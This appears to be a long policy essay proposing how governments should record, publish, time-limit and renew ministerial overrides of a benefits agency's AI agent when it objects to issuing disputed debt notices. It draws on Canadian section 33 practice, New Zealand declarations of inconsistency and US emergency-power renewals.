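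Lenczner Slaght's *A New Constitutional Guarantee of Judicial Review* (2026) reports that the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the application because it thought political oversight was an adequate alternative. The Supreme Court disagreed, because politicians could not change the commissioner's conclusions and only a court would rule on whether they were legal. It struck down the restriction on review. *Canadian Constitution Guarantees Availability of Judicial Review* (2026), by the law firm Davies, explains that courts must be able to review every use of power that a legislature has delegated, from regulations to individual decisions. They can ask whether the official stayed within the legal limits, served the purpose of the power and acted rationally, on questions of fact as well as law.

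A court would therefore scrutinize an override by a Canadian minister much more closely than one enacted by a legislature. Under section 33, a court checks little more than the form of the declaration. When a minister overrides the agent under a statutory power, a court can examine whether averaging fits the statute and whether she had a rational basis for sending 8,700 doubtful notices. The legislature could not use section 33 to remove this review either, because the Court based its ruling on the Constitution Act, 1867, and section 33 applies only to certain Charter rights.

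It is less certain how closely a court would review the decision. The Supreme Court left open the minimum standard of review, so a legislature might still tell judges to defer heavily to the minister. People who want ministers to act quickly will dislike the uncertainty, since a minister could release the notices in an afternoon and spend two years in court defending them. For the recipients, the chance to go to court is the main attraction of this route, because their lawyer would start with a dated document in which the agent told the minister what was wrong.

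### The provisional override

The provisional override, which lapses without a confirming vote, is meant for orders that can't wait for the legislature but are too important to leave to one official.

British spending rules already contain a cautious version of this idea. A department that wants to start work on a new policy before the law authorising it has passed can borrow from a reserve called the Contingencies Fund. HM Treasury requires the spending to be urgent and in the public interest, and adds that "political imperative is not enough". The bill must also have passed its second reading in the House of Commons and be virtually certain to become law, because the minister is relying on a vote that hasn't happened. The department has to tell Parliament what it is doing, why, and when it expects to return to normal procedure.

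As the debt notices show, an override can do harm before it lapses. Suppose the minister overrides the agent on a Monday, the legislature has 21 days to confirm, and the agency posts all the notices by Thursday. If members vote no on the last day, the override lapses, but 8,700 people have already received a doubtful demand. If a third of them have paid an average of £600, the agency is holding £1.74 million (2,900 × £600) that it may have no right to keep. A lapse helps only if it reverses what the agency has already done. The agency should have to stop collecting, write to everyone affected and return the money unless it can prove the debt by a lawful method.

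Narrowing the override at the start would be better still. The agent raised no objection to 3,300 of the 12,000 notices, so the agency can send those without anyone's signature. The minister would then have to explain why the other 8,700 can't wait three weeks, which she would probably find difficult.

If a floodgate is opened while campers are downstream, people voting on the decision three weeks later can only judge whoever gave the order. For irreversible acts, the rules should therefore require a second signature in advance, from someone who can be reached within minutes and does not work for the same minister. Northern Ireland has a similar rule for urgent directions. The First Minister and deputy First Minister decide jointly, and the minister who wants to proceed must, as far as practicable, explain to them in writing the consequences of waiting. An engineer at a reservoir has no time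 to write a memo, but she could state the danger in one recorded sentence.

The body that must confirm an override may also be unavailable. Northern Ireland's Executive collapsed in February 2022, and for months only a caretaker finance minister could approve directions. When he left office in October, three were still waiting for his decision. Parliaments also close for elections and holidays. If the deadline for confirmation stopped running during those periods, a minister could override an objection on the day parliament dissolved and go months without a check. The deadline should therefore run in calendar days, and a standing committee should be able to extend the override briefly until the full chamber returns.

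An override should lapse unless members vote to confirm it. A government usually controls the parliamentary timetable, so if an override stayed in force until members voted it down, ministers could simply avoid holding the vote. Even then, members of the governing party will probably confirm most overrides, and they may feel more pressure to do so once the notices have gone out and a reversal would be expensive. Members could borrow a test from the Treasury. When a department has spent money without the necessary Treasury consent, the Treasury may approve the spending afterwards only if it would have agreed at the right time. Members could likewise ask whether they would have approved the override on the Monday, before anyone had sent a notice.

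The Treasury cannot give consent afterwards where a statute required it in advance. Likewise, a confirmation vote should not validate an override that the minister had no power to make, such as one covering false statements to voters.

A minister who loses the vote or lets the deadline pass might sign the same override again the next day. The rules should forbid a second provisional override of the same objection unless the facts have changed. They should also let courts review an override after it has lapsed or been withdrawn. Otherwise a minister could act on an override, withdraw it before a legal challenge is heard and argue that the judges have nothing left to decide.

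### Comparing the routes

| | Legislature | Minister or agency head | Provisional override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually weeks or months | Hours | Hours, then a vote by the deadline |
| Visibility | Public debate and a published law, though a rushed or bulky bill can hide a lot | Depends on a duty to publish, and secrecy is easy | Public by the time of the vote, unless a closed committee decides |
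| Review by courts | Narrow in Canada if the legislature uses section 33 | Broad, covering law, purpose and facts in Canada | Broad at first; probably still broad if members confirm by a simple motion, narrower if they pass a statute that invokes section 33 |
| Main risk of abuse | A majority approves a wrong done to unpopular people | The official judges an objection to her own order | The damage happens before the vote, or the minister keeps renewing |

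Ministers will want to use the provisional route for everything, and they need only claim urgency to do so. The manager gave the benefits agent until the end of the week, for example, but she set that deadline herself. A filling reservoir is urgent regardless of any savings promised in a budget. The rules should count an order as urgent only when waiting would cause harm that does not result from a deadline the government chose, and the minister should have to name that harm when she signs the order.

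## Recording and publishing each override

A minister who must name a harm before she signs an override will probably take more care if she knows someone else will read her reasons. "Transparency" can refer to four different arrangements. An agency can keep a private log of overrides, notify an overseer such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee, publish each override, or tell the people the override affects.

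### Who finds out

| Arrangement | Abuse it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private log | A manager denies that the agent objected, or rewrites the objection | Anything the agency's leaders prefer to ignore |
| Notice to an overseer | One office overrides every objection for months, or a secret unit misuses its powers | Abuses that the overseer tolerates or has no time to investigate |
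| Publication | Ministers do something they have publicly denied, or the overseer does nothing | Overrides too technical or dull for outsiders to look up |
| Notice to the people affected | The agency makes a mistake about one person that only she can spot | Harm to people whom the agency can't identify or can't safely tell |

The log comes first because the other three arrangements depend on it. The agent should write its entry when it halts and send a copy straight to the auditor, so that nobody in the agency can edit the only version. The log should also include objections that nobody overrode. Otherwise the manager could withdraw her order for 12,000 debt notices on Monday and issue 40 orders on Tuesday, each too small to trigger the agent's checks, and there would be no override to report. An auditor who saw Monday's halt next to Tuesday's orders would know that she had split the original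 order to avoid the checks.

People who receive the debt notices have information that no overseer has. A woman who worked only from March to June knows that she earned nothing in September, while an auditor sees a yearly total. The agency could add three sentences to her letter:

> Our AI system objected to how we calculated this debt. The minister overrode that objection on 11 March 2027 (register entry 27-014). You can ask us to recalculate the debt from your payslips.

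Agencies will resist this because it invites appeals. If one recipient in ten appeals, 8,700 doubtful notices will produce 870 cases. But those appeals are the cheapest way to find out which debts are wrong, and a minister who expects them has a reason to read the agent's objection properly. If the agency can't warn the person, as when the agent objects to a search of a suspect's messages, the notice should wait until the investigation ends.

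### The override register

The override register is the official record of overrides. The sample entry below is invented and assumes that the law lets ministers override objections of this kind.

| Field | What belongs in it | Entry 27-014 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The instruction, who gave it, and how many people the objection concerns | "Issue 12,000 overpayment notices by Friday." Head of Debt Recovery, 8 March 2027. The objection concerns 8,700 people. The agency sent the other 3,300 notices. |
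| Objection | The agent's own words, unedited | "I have not sent 8,700 of these notices. They divide a yearly income by 26. Section 14 of the Benefits Act counts what a person earned in each fortnight. Many recipients may owe less than the notice demands, or nothing." |
| Ground | The type of objection, the legal provision, and whether officials can override it | Illegality (Benefits Act, section 14). Officials can override it. |
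| System version | The product, its version and the date of the last change | Casework Agent 4.2, updated 1 February 2027 |
| Decision-maker | A named person and her office | Ruth Allan, Minister for Benefits |
| Reasons | An answer to this particular objection | "Regulation 9 permits averaging where an employer has not supplied fortnightly records. My department's lawyers advise that it covers these cases." |
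| Date | When she signed and when the agency acted | Signed 11 March 2027. Notices sent 12 March. |
| Expiry | The day the override ends | 11 June 2027 |
| Outcome | What happened afterwards, and who established it | Added 30 September 2027: 870 people appealed. The tribunal has decided 600 appeals and reduced or cancelled the debt in 420. |

The agency should publish the objection in the agent's own words. From these, a reader can learn that thousands of people may not owe the money, and a recipient's lawyer can find the section of the Act to cite. Officials will be tempted to publish a summary instead, such as "The system raised a query about income data", which is accurate but does not show how serious the objection is. The agency may need to remove names and other personal details before publication, but the auditor should have the full text.

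The Canadian override shows that a record can be public and still contain very little. Under *Ford*, a legislature need only cite the numbers of the Charter sections it is overriding. Billingsley (2002), in *Section 33*, points out that a government can bury the declaration in a long statute. Leckey (2024), in *Legislative Choices in Using Section 33 and Judicial Scrutiny*, argues that a legislature's choices about scope and timing may greatly affect what voters know about a law's impact on rights. A register with only the ground field would have the same weakness, since "Illegality, section 14" means nothing to most readers.

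The United States Constitution's rules on vetoes are a better model. A president who vetoes a bill returns it with his objections, and the house where the bill began must enter them in full in its journal before it reconsiders the bill. When each house votes on overriding him, its journal must name the members who voted for and against. For other votes, the Constitution requires names only if a fifth of the members present ask for them.

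A legislature that overrides an AI objection should likewise record how each member voted. Members could then no longer blame the legislature as a whole. Voters learn less from the names when party leaders dictate the vote, though they can still ask their own representative to defend the vote.

The outcome field is the easiest to neglect, because somebody has to return to the entry months later. Without it, officials never learn how often the agent is right. Suppose reviewers eventually agree with the agent on 12 of 40 legal objections that ministers overrode. The next minister then has reason to put the chance that the agent is right at about 30 per cent, three times the 10 per cent at which she should hold the notices. The agent's overall record is probably better, because ministers override the objections they find least convincing. But the next minister is also unconvinced by the objection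 she is considering, so those 40 cases are a fair comparison.

Appeals alone are misleading. In the sample entry, the tribunal upheld 70 per cent of the appeals it decided, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Others with equally strong cases may have paid because they were frightened or couldn't find their payslips. An auditor could estimate how many by recalculating a random sample of 200 of the 7,830 debts that nobody appealed.

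### Public but unnoticed

Other public overrides besides Quebec's pension laws also escaped attention. In *The Notwithstanding Mechanism and Public Discussion* (2001), the Canadian legal scholar Tsvi Kahana examined what he called the "ignored practice" of section 33. Drawing on his data, Billingsley counts 17 uses of the clause between 1982 and 2002, 14 of them in Quebec. Two of those 14 were the override that Quebec added to all its statutes and the one for its sign law. The other twelve, in five pension laws, six education laws and one agricultural law, received no public attention.

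Even a minister could be unaware of an override. In April 2002 Alberta's justice minister, Dave Hancock, said his government would consider using the clause without a referendum only to protect a heterosexual definition of marriage. Alberta had already done that in 2000, and Billingsley infers from the remark that Hancock didn't know.

These cases are strong evidence against Borovoy's argument that political difficulty is a safeguard. Kahana (2002), in *Understanding the Notwithstanding Mechanism*, likewise treats the risk of public condemnation as a constraint on legislatures. The risk was real when people noticed. Alberta, for example, withdrew its sterilisation bill within a day of introducing it. But the government ran no such risk in most of the cases Billingsley counts.

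Some of the overrides may have drawn little attention because few people would have minded them even if they had known. Several of the pension laws treated men and women differently, and the agricultural law protected age restrictions. We can't tell from the lack of attention whether an override was harmless or was harmful but never found. But people who lose money because of debt notices would certainly care, so their silence would more likely mean that they didn't know about the override.

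Overrides attract less public attention as they become more common. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *A Call to Action* (2025) reports that Ontario's use of the clause for election spending limits drew a milder reaction than its earlier threat to use it over Toronto's city council, and describes a trend in which each use matters less to the public than the last. A register of AI overrides could produce the same fatigue much faster. Canadian legislatures took 20 years to produce 17 overrides, while a busy government could record that many in a month.

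The register could rank entries by the number of people affected, so that the 8,700 debts come before a dispute about one form. Welfare groups and journalists could subscribe to alerts for a particular agency. Each agency head could give the legislature a yearly list of overrides, with the outcomes of earlier ones.

Earlier publication would help more. *A democratic check on Section 33*, in National Magazine, describes a proposal by the constitutional scholar Kerri Froc and Jason MacLean to require meaningful public consultation before a section 33 override takes effect. Full consultation on every AI objection would be far too slow, but the debt notices are not urgent, so the agency could publish the entry ten days before it sends them. A payroll company might reply that it did supply fortnightly records, which would answer the minister's argument before anyone received a demand. For an urgent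 order, the agency would publish as soon as it acted.

### Making the government reply

New Zealand, like Victoria, makes ministers respond when a court declares a statute inconsistent with protected rights. Its Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that senior courts could make such declarations. RNZ's *When courts tell parliament 'no', what next?* (2022) reports that the justice minister conceded four years later that nothing ensured that the government or Parliament would seriously reconsider a law after one.

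The first draft of a bill to fix this only required the Attorney-General to report the declaration to Parliament. In its report on New Zealand Parliament's *New Zealand Bill of Rights (Declarations of Inconsistency) Amendment Bill*, the select committee called that requirement merely "mechanical" and added a duty for the government to respond. Under New Zealand Parliament's *New Zealand Bill of Rights (Declarations of Inconsistency) Amendment Act 2022*, the Attorney-General must notify the House of Representatives within six sitting days after the declaration becomes final. The minister responsible for the law must then present the government's response within six months, unless the House changes the deadline. Under Parliament's own rules, a select committee reports within four months, and members debate the declaration, the committee's report and the government's response.

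McGuinness Institute's *Make It 16 Inc v Attorney-General [2022] NZSC 134* records that the first declaration after the Act was passed came on 21 November 2022 and concerned the minimum voting age of 18. The House debated it on 29 August 2023, just over nine months later. The Parliament TV (2023) recording of that sitting also includes the first reading of a bill to lower the voting age for local elections. The bill was a partial answer, because the declaration had also covered parliamentary elections, but ministers had to give that answer in public.

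A duty to reply to a court's declaration can't make the government agree with it. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2025) made declarations about laws that let courts keep some offenders under restrictions after their sentences end. It stressed that the laws stayed in force and that the orders against the man who brought the case would not change. *Taming of MMP by the formation of a true coalition government*, an essay by a public law practitioner, reports that clients see no point in seeking a declaration if the government won't act on it. Their view is reasonable, since a client who pays for a lawsuit usually wants her own situation to change. A duty to reply does more for people who weren't in court, because it puts the government's position on the record, where opponents can use it.

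The minister's reasons for overriding an AI already serve as a kind of reply to its objection, so the New Zealand rule would be most useful later, when a court, tribunal or auditor finds that the agent was right. The register could then start a deadline for the minister to tell the legislature what she will do about the people affected. Six months would be too long for the debt notices. If 8,700 people are each repaying £40 a month, the agency would collect another £2.09 million in that time. Thirty days would be more reasonable, with collection suspended in the meantime.

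### Counting overrides inside an AI company

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind researcher, applies similar ideas to a company that sells AI to governments. It sets two standards for work with bodies that can use force or investigate or detain people. The company's AI must not help select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and it must not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody had a specific reason to investigate.

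A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against these standards. At least four members would come from AI research, and members from sales-related teams could not review their own deals. The body could not block a contract. It would have to state in its findings which documents it examined and the grounds for its conclusion.

If the review body finds that a contract breaches a standard, it has two business days to tell the chief scientist, who has another two to decide whether to proceed or refer the matter to the chief executive. Nobody else in the company can authorise the contract. Whoever decides to proceed must answer the specific finding in writing within 30 days, and a new contract can't go ahead until they have done so. The review body can then write a response if a majority of its members still disagree. If at least six of the seven members still disagree, or at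 least five when the finding concerns the use of force, the documents go to a committee of the company's board, which doesn't have to act.

The main sanction is a yearly report to the company's AI staff. It gives the number of findings that leadership overrode, the rank of the person who decided, and whether the review body maintained its disagreement. To stop leaders from quietly abolishing the body, the framework requires 30 days' notice to the same staff before any change to the body's mandate. A notice of dissolution must disclose the outstanding findings. Cutting the body's budget or leaving its seats empty also counts as a change to its mandate.

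The framework does not bind any state. The company would adopt its rules voluntarily and could drop them after a month's notice. According to the framework, no major cloud provider has adopted anything comparable. The public would not receive the report, and staff would see only the totals, because the framework treats the findings and explanations as confidential legal advice. Internal reporting might still restrain a company whose researchers are hard to replace and might resign. People who receive debt notices cannot put similar pressure on a benefits agency, so a government register needs to give the public the objections and reasons as well as the totals.

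The yearly report still has several details worth copying. It counts findings separately for each agency and end user, so a dozen overrides under one large contract can't be reported as one. A government register should likewise count the objections overridden rather than the documents signed. A minister who releases 40 halted batches with one document has overridden 40 objections, unless they are true repeats.

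The right of response would also work for an AI agent. The agent could record once whether the minister's reasons answer its objection, for example by noting that Regulation 9 covers only employers with fewer than five staff. The response would not delay the order, so it would not restart the argument, but a court would have a record of both sides.

Staff could also ask whether leadership had overridden a finding about their project. If leadership had, the company could not require them to stay on the project. A clerk in the benefits agency might want the same protection before she starts phoning people on the list of 8,700.

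### Secret overrides

Publishing an override immediately can do harm, for example when the override lets an intelligence agency search a suspect's messages. Three methods can limit what the public learns while keeping some checks in place.

Delayed publication suits operations that end. The entry should carry a release date from the start, perhaps 12 months ahead, and someone other than the minister should have to approve any extension. Otherwise the minister could keep postponing publication to avoid embarrassment. The register should number entries in sequence and show the number and release date of each sealed one, so that outsiders know it exists and when to expect it. The agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed text, a code that anyone can recompute once the text appears. If an official had rewritten the reasons in the meantime, the codes would not match.

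A committee of legislators with security clearances can read the full entry within days, while the operation is still under way. But it can't tell voters the details, and it depends heavily on what the agency chooses to show it. The contract framework handles a similar problem by having its cleared members write an unclassified summary for the rest of the review body. If the other members doubt that summary, they can ask an independent person with clearance to write a second one. A legislature could likewise let its committee write an unclassified summary and report publicly that it disagreed with an override, without describing the operation.

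Published totals reveal the least, but they still expose some abuses. If the number of secret overrides rises from 3 to 60 in a year, members of parliament can demand an explanation without knowing about any particular operation. If the count were not published, as with Britain's confidential ministerial directions, nobody outside government would notice the rise. Yearly totals would be safer than monthly ones, because a monthly total that goes from zero to one just after a well-known arrest might confirm what the agency did.

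These methods work best together. The committee would read each entry promptly, the public would see the yearly total, and the full entry would be published once the danger had passed. American rules on legislative journals let each house withhold parts that require secrecy, but the house must still keep the journal. A secret override should likewise be recorded in full on the first day, because an agency that writes its reasons a year later will write them to fit what happened.

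### When voters approve

The most serious objection to publicity is that it may reward the government, because an override can be popular, as Bill 21 was in Quebec. Billingsley found in 2002 that no Canadian government had ever lost office directly because of the notwithstanding clause. Angus Reid Institute's *Notwithstanding Clause* reports that in Quebec, the province that has used the clause most, the share of people who would keep it has grown from 53 to 63 per cent.

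AI objections could make this worse. A court's judgment carries some prestige, but many voters would enjoy seeing a minister overrule a computer. She could announce that she had refused to let software protect people who cheat the benefits system, and the register entry would publicize her decision. She might order something she expects the agent to refuse so that she can publicly override it.

There is some evidence that voters respond to the timing of an override and to courts' views of the law, as well as to the override itself. In an April 2026 survey by the polling company Leger (2026), Canadians divided almost evenly on the use of section 33, with 40 per cent in favour and 39 per cent against, but 46 per cent opposed using it pre-emptively and 31 per cent were in favour. Leckey cites a 2022 survey about Quebec's law on religious symbols, in which 64.5 per cent of Quebecers thought it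 important for the Supreme Court to give an opinion on whether the law was discriminatory. Only 46.7 per cent would keep supporting the law if courts confirmed that it violated rights.

The second survey's result remains untested because the Court issued no such declaration in 2026, and people often predict their own reactions badly. Both results fit Gulliver's hope, in *Something to Declare* (2026), that court declarations can check populist uses of the clause. They also suggest that the outcome field could matter politically. Overruling an AI may be popular in March, but less so in September, after a tribunal finds that 420 people received wrong demands.

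Some voters will approve even then, so a drafter should not assume that publicity will deter ministers. Publication still gives lawyers the evidence they need and shows auditors where to look. When most people are hostile to debtors, the letter to each recipient is even more useful than publication, because she can appeal her own debt without first winning anyone's sympathy.

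## Setting an expiry date and rules for renewal

The minister's override in the sample register entry lasts three months, from 11 March to 11 June 2027. Under section 33, a legislature's override can last up to five years. Both limits are sunsets, meaning that the override ends then unless someone renews it. A drafter has to decide how long an override should last and how hard it should be to renew.

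### Why Canada chose five years

In 1981, Pierre Trudeau agreed to a broader override that covered fundamental freedoms, on the condition that every override expire after five years unless the legislature re-enacted it. *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024), a study for Canada's Library of Parliament, recounts the agreement.

*What is the notwithstanding clause* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2018) explains that the term matches the normal maximum life of a legislature, so the public can use an election to challenge an override before it comes up for renewal. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg, quoted by Brosseau and Dodsworth, expected renewal to force regular reconsideration of the override, often after a change of government. This is plausible, since new ministers can drop a predecessor's override without admitting a mistake of their own.

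Section 33 leaves a gap by letting a legislature renew an override before its term ends. Quebec made two education overrides in 1986 and renewed them in 1988, before the next provincial election. A government that expects to lose can do the same, leaving its successor with a new five-year override. The successor can repeal the override, but without the early renewal it could have simply let it expire. A rule for overriding AI objections should allow renewal only in the last few weeks of an override's term.

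The electoral argument is much weaker when a minister signs the override. She may have moved to another department by the summer, and few people will choose a government based on how one agency calculates fortnightly income. A court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee could review the debt notices within months, so a five-year term for the override would mostly delay that review.

A long override is harder to justify when the objection comes from software that the supplier replaces within months. If a minister had overridden an AI's legal objection in 2022 for five years, partly because AI systems then were mediocre at law exams, her decision would still apply in 2027. The override might still be correct, but AI systems' exam results had improved so much by 2025 that one of her reasons would have disappeared.

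### What happened when overrides came up for renewal

Canadian legislatures have faced this decision many times. The table leaves out the override that Quebec added to all its statutes in 1982, and any override that ended before its first renewal was due.

| Override | Made | Renewals | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Quebec pension laws | 1986 | 7 each | Nothing before January 2025, when the latest term was due to end |
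| Quebec managers' pension law | 2001 | 4 | The same |
| Two Quebec laws on education bodies | 1986 | 3 each | Repeal in 2001 |
| Quebec law on Cree, Inuit and Naskapi education | 1986 | 5 | Expiry in 2008 |
| Quebec Education Act | 1988 | 4 | Expiry in 2008 |
| Quebec sign law | 1988 | 0 | Expiry in 1993 |
| Quebec law on school elections | 1989 | 1 | Repeal in 1999 |
| Quebec law on private education | 1992 | 0 | Expiry in 1997 |
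| Alberta marriage law | 2000 | 0 | Expiry in 2005 |
| Quebec law on religious programmes in schools | 2005 | 0 | Expiry in 2008 |
| Bill 21 | 2019 | 1 | Nothing yet; the current term ends in 2029 |

That makes 49 renewals and only six expiries. Most of the six are weak evidence of whether a deadline makes politicians reconsider. Three came in July 2008, when Quebec's permission for its schools to offer religious programmes ended. Alberta's override protected nothing by the time it expired in March 2005, because the Supreme Court had confirmed three months earlier that only the federal Parliament can decide who may marry.

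The sign law is the best evidence that a sunset can work. Quebec's 1988 version allowed bilingual signs inside shops but required French alone outside. The law was notorious by the time its five-year override ended in 1993, and the National Assembly lifted the ban on English signs, requiring only that French be "markedly predominant". Hogg was right that governments would change, but Liberal, Parti Québécois and Coalition Avenir Québec governments all renewed the pension overrides, which hardly anyone was watching.

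The National Assembly renewed its override for Bill 21 despite plenty of criticism. Quebecers had re-elected the government between the first declaration and the renewal, so the electoral safeguard worked as intended, but the minority still lost. The chair of the English Montreal School Board pointed out to CityNews that Quebec now has a minority government. If it still does in 2029, renewal will need votes from at least one other party, though a popular law may well attract them.

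American presidents renew their emergency powers every year. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires a president to announce an emergency publicly, makes it lapse after a year by default and gives Congress a procedure for overturning it. The president can renew it without Congress's approval, so the yearly deadline ends an emergency only if the person who holds the powers no longer wants them.

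On 14 November 1979 the US president declared an emergency to block Iranian government property. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* dates the emergency's latest renewal to 5 November 2025. Such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so this one must have been renewed 46 times. Presidents of both parties signed the renewals.

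The stated reasons for renewal can be very thin by then. In September 2024 the president extended the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was its 23rd renewal. The notice, reproduced in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, gives the reason in half a sentence: "Because the terrorist threat continues". It doesn't explain how the threat had changed in 23 years or which powers the government still needed. These two emergencies lasted unusually long, so they don't show how long a typical one lasts, but they show that emergency powers can last for decades despite a one-year limit.

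### How long an override can be expected to last

Suppose each term lasts T years and the chance of renewal is always r. The override is certain to get one term. It gets another with probability r, a further one with probability r², and so on. The expected number of terms is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r), so

expected life = T / (1 − r).

If the chance of renewal, r, is 0.9 at every expiry, an override with a five-year term has an expected life of 50 years, and one with a one-year term has an expected life of 10. Shortening the term seems to cut the expected life by 40 years.

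In Canada, r has been close to that value. Legislatures renewed 49 of the 55 overrides that reached a renewal decision, or 89 per cent, which implies an expected life of about 46 years. Five pension laws account for 32 of those renewals, and one vote may have covered several of the laws. Without those renewals, the rate is 17 out of 23, or 74 per cent, and the expected life falls to about 19 years. Both estimates are somewhat too long because they ignore overrides that a legislature repealed early.

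The larger problem is that r may depend on T. Suppose overrides end mainly because the world changes, as when schools drop religious programmes. Much less changes in one year than in five, so an override with a one-year term is more likely to be renewed each time. A 90 per cent chance of surviving five years is equivalent to a 97.9 per cent chance of surviving each year, since 0.979⁵ is about 0.9. With r at 0.979, a one-year term gives an expected life of about 48 years, close to the original 50.

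Frequent renewals can also become routine. The Iran emergency was renewed 46 times in a row. If each renewal had a 90% chance (r = 0.9), a run that long would happen less than 1% of the time, so the true chance was probably a good deal higher. A minister who has to renew 30 overrides every quarter will probably sign them all in one sitting.

A shorter term therefore helps only if someone reconsiders the override at each renewal. A longer term may even make renewal less likely, since an official who readily extends a pilot scheme for a month may hesitate to commit to five more years. A drafter who wants certainty can limit the number of renewals. With one-year terms, a 90% chance of each renewal and a maximum of two renewals, the expected life is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71 years, and no override can last longer than three. The limit has to be written into the rules, because the judges in the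 Bill 21 case disagreed about whether section 33 has an unwritten one.

### Requiring a larger majority each time

Another way to lower r is to raise the number of votes needed at each renewal. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed this for emergency powers, and section 37 of South Africa's constitution applies a version of it to states of emergency.

In a hypothetical legislature with 100 seats, the government holds 54. The first renewal of an override needs 51 votes, the second needs 60, and every later one needs 70. The government can pass the first alone, but needs six votes from other parties for the second and sixteen for each one after that. If the chance of renewal is 0.9 the first time, 0.5 the second and 0.2 each time after that, the expected number of terms is 1 + 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.09 + …, or about 2.5. With one-year terms, the override lasts about two and a half years on average,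 rather than the ten it would last if every renewal had a 0.9 chance.

Raising the threshold for each renewal makes an override harder to extend as the excuse of urgency weakens, which pushes governments to fix the cause of the objection. A government that needed to act in March has had time by the following March to find a permanent solution. If the agent objects that the Benefits Act counts income by the fortnight, an ordinary majority can amend the Act and remove the grounds for the objection. If the agent refuses to open a floodgate because its map shows a campsite that closed years ago, the reservoir's operators can correct the map.

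Supermajority requirements for renewal work badly when an objection does not rest on a law or fact that can be corrected. Suppose the agent objects on ethical grounds to sending lawful, accurate notices in the week before Christmas. There is no statute to amend and no factual error to correct. At the second renewal, 41 members could block the override, and the agent's ethical view would prevail over the wishes of an elected majority. Overrides are meant to prevent that outcome, so renewals for ethical objections should need only an ordinary majority.

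A higher threshold also does not protect people whom both main parties are happy to see lose. Victoria's law on prisoners' time in the open air passed with the support of both government and opposition, and would probably have met a 60 per cent threshold too.

Ministers can sign an override without a majority vote, but the rules can require a higher level of approval for each renewal. The minister could make the first override, the cabinet could approve a renewal, and any further renewal could require a vote in the legislature. This also brings in people who didn't make the original decision. A cabinet that has already budgeted for the savings will be less independent than it looks, so the legislature's vote shouldn't come much later than the second renewal.

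### A date, a finished order or a new model

An override of an AI's objection can expire on a set date, when officials have carried out the order, or when the supplier changes the model. Most overrides need more than one of these conditions, and the right ones depend on the order.

An expiry date alone is too loose a limit when an override is for a single batch of notices. The agency sent the notices on 12 March, the day after the minister signed, but her override runs until 11 June. The manager could use it to release a similar batch during the other 91 days. If the minister meant to approve only this batch, her override should end when the agency has sent it. If she meant to approve the method, the override should state that and cover true repeats until the expiry date.

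An override that ends when a task is complete needs to specify which act completes it. Debt recovery might be complete when the agency posts the notices, when the last debtor pays or when the last appeal closes, which could take years. The wording "This override ends when the agency has posted the 8,700 notices" leaves little room for dispute. The override also needs a final date, because otherwise it would continue indefinitely if the work stalled.

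A new model matters because it provides a second opinion. Suppose the minister thought there was an 8 per cent chance that Casework Agent 4.2 was right about averaging, just below the 10 per cent at which she should hold the notices. In May the supplier delivers version 5, and the agency runs it on the same order. Assume that version 5 objects to 80 per cent of bad orders and 20 per cent of good ones. If it objects, the odds that the order is bad quadruple from 8:92 to 32:92, a chance of about 26 per cent, so she should stop any further notices. If it doesn't object, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

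These figures assume that the new version's mistakes are independent of the old one's. If the supplier built version 5 from version 4.2 and it repeats the earlier misreading of the statute, its objection adds almost no evidence and the chance stays near 8 per cent. A lack of objection would be equally uninformative if the supplier had merely made version 5 less willing to object. The agency should therefore ask version 5 for its reasons and check whether they contain anything new, such as a tribunal ruling that version 4.2 never had.

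If every override lapsed automatically when the model changed, a company could end a minister's override by shipping an update, perhaps without intending to. The agency would also have a reason to refuse updates, including security fixes, while it relied on an override. A better rule would require the agency to test the new version on the order within a week. If the new version objects, the override should lapse after 14 days unless the minister answers the new objection in writing. If it doesn't object, the agent will carry out the order without an override, and the register should record why the override ended.

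The rules also have to define what counts as a new model, since suppliers may update a model every few days. Version numbers are a poor test because the supplier chooses them. The auditor could instead keep 200 past orders, including some that the old version stopped, and run each update on them. If an update's answers differ from the old version's on more than four orders, the agency should treat it as a new model. The agency shouldn't choose the 200 orders, because it could pick easy ones that every version would approve.

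### Fresh reasons at renewal

To renew the override in June, the minister should have to explain what has happened since March as well as why she disagreed with the agent. François Chevrette, a law professor whom Brosseau and Dodsworth cite, defended section 33 in 1989 partly because people would reflect on an override and politicians might change their minds by the time it came up for renewal. A minister who copies her March reasons into the June entry has neither reflected on the override nor changed her mind.

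A renewal of entry 27-014 should therefore state how many people appealed and how many won, what a random sample of the other debts showed, and why the department still hasn't settled the legal question. If Regulation 9 permits averaging, the department could have asked a court to confirm it by now, or the minister could have clarified the regulation.

The term should be long enough to produce some evidence. By September the tribunal has decided 600 appeals, but in June it might have decided only 50. If it had found for the debtor in 35 of them, that would already be a strong warning, but a very cautious or very stubborn minister could still say it was too early to judge. With a one-month term there might be no decided appeals at all, and the minister would be renewing on the same information as before. Where appeals are slow, the auditor's sample can supply evidence sooner.

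Who signs a renewal matters as much as the length of the form. Hogg expected a change of government to bring in people with no stake in the first decision. A ministerial override can have some of the same benefit if someone other than the minister decides on renewal, or at least if the minister must publish the auditor's advice beside her own reasons. She may still ignore the advice, but a debtor's lawyer would also have it.

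### What happens to acts already done

An override can expire without anyone having found it wrong. The minister may have let it lapse because the agency had finished the work. Expiry alone therefore shouldn't oblige the agency to cancel every notice and refund every payment, although it would have to do so if a provisional override failed for lack of a confirming vote. If a court or tribunal later finds the debts unlawful, that ruling should require the refunds.

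Work that the agency hasn't started is also simple. If 2,000 notices remain in the queue on 11 June, the agent should hold them.

An expiry date is hardest to apply to acts that continue after the override ends. If all 8,700 people are still repaying £40 a month, the agency collects £348,000 every month despite an objection that nobody is currently overriding. Letting those payments continue would make the expiry date almost meaningless for the people it was supposed to help. The agency should suspend collection on the day the override ends, and resume it only after the override is renewed or each debt is recalculated by a method the agent doesn't object to.

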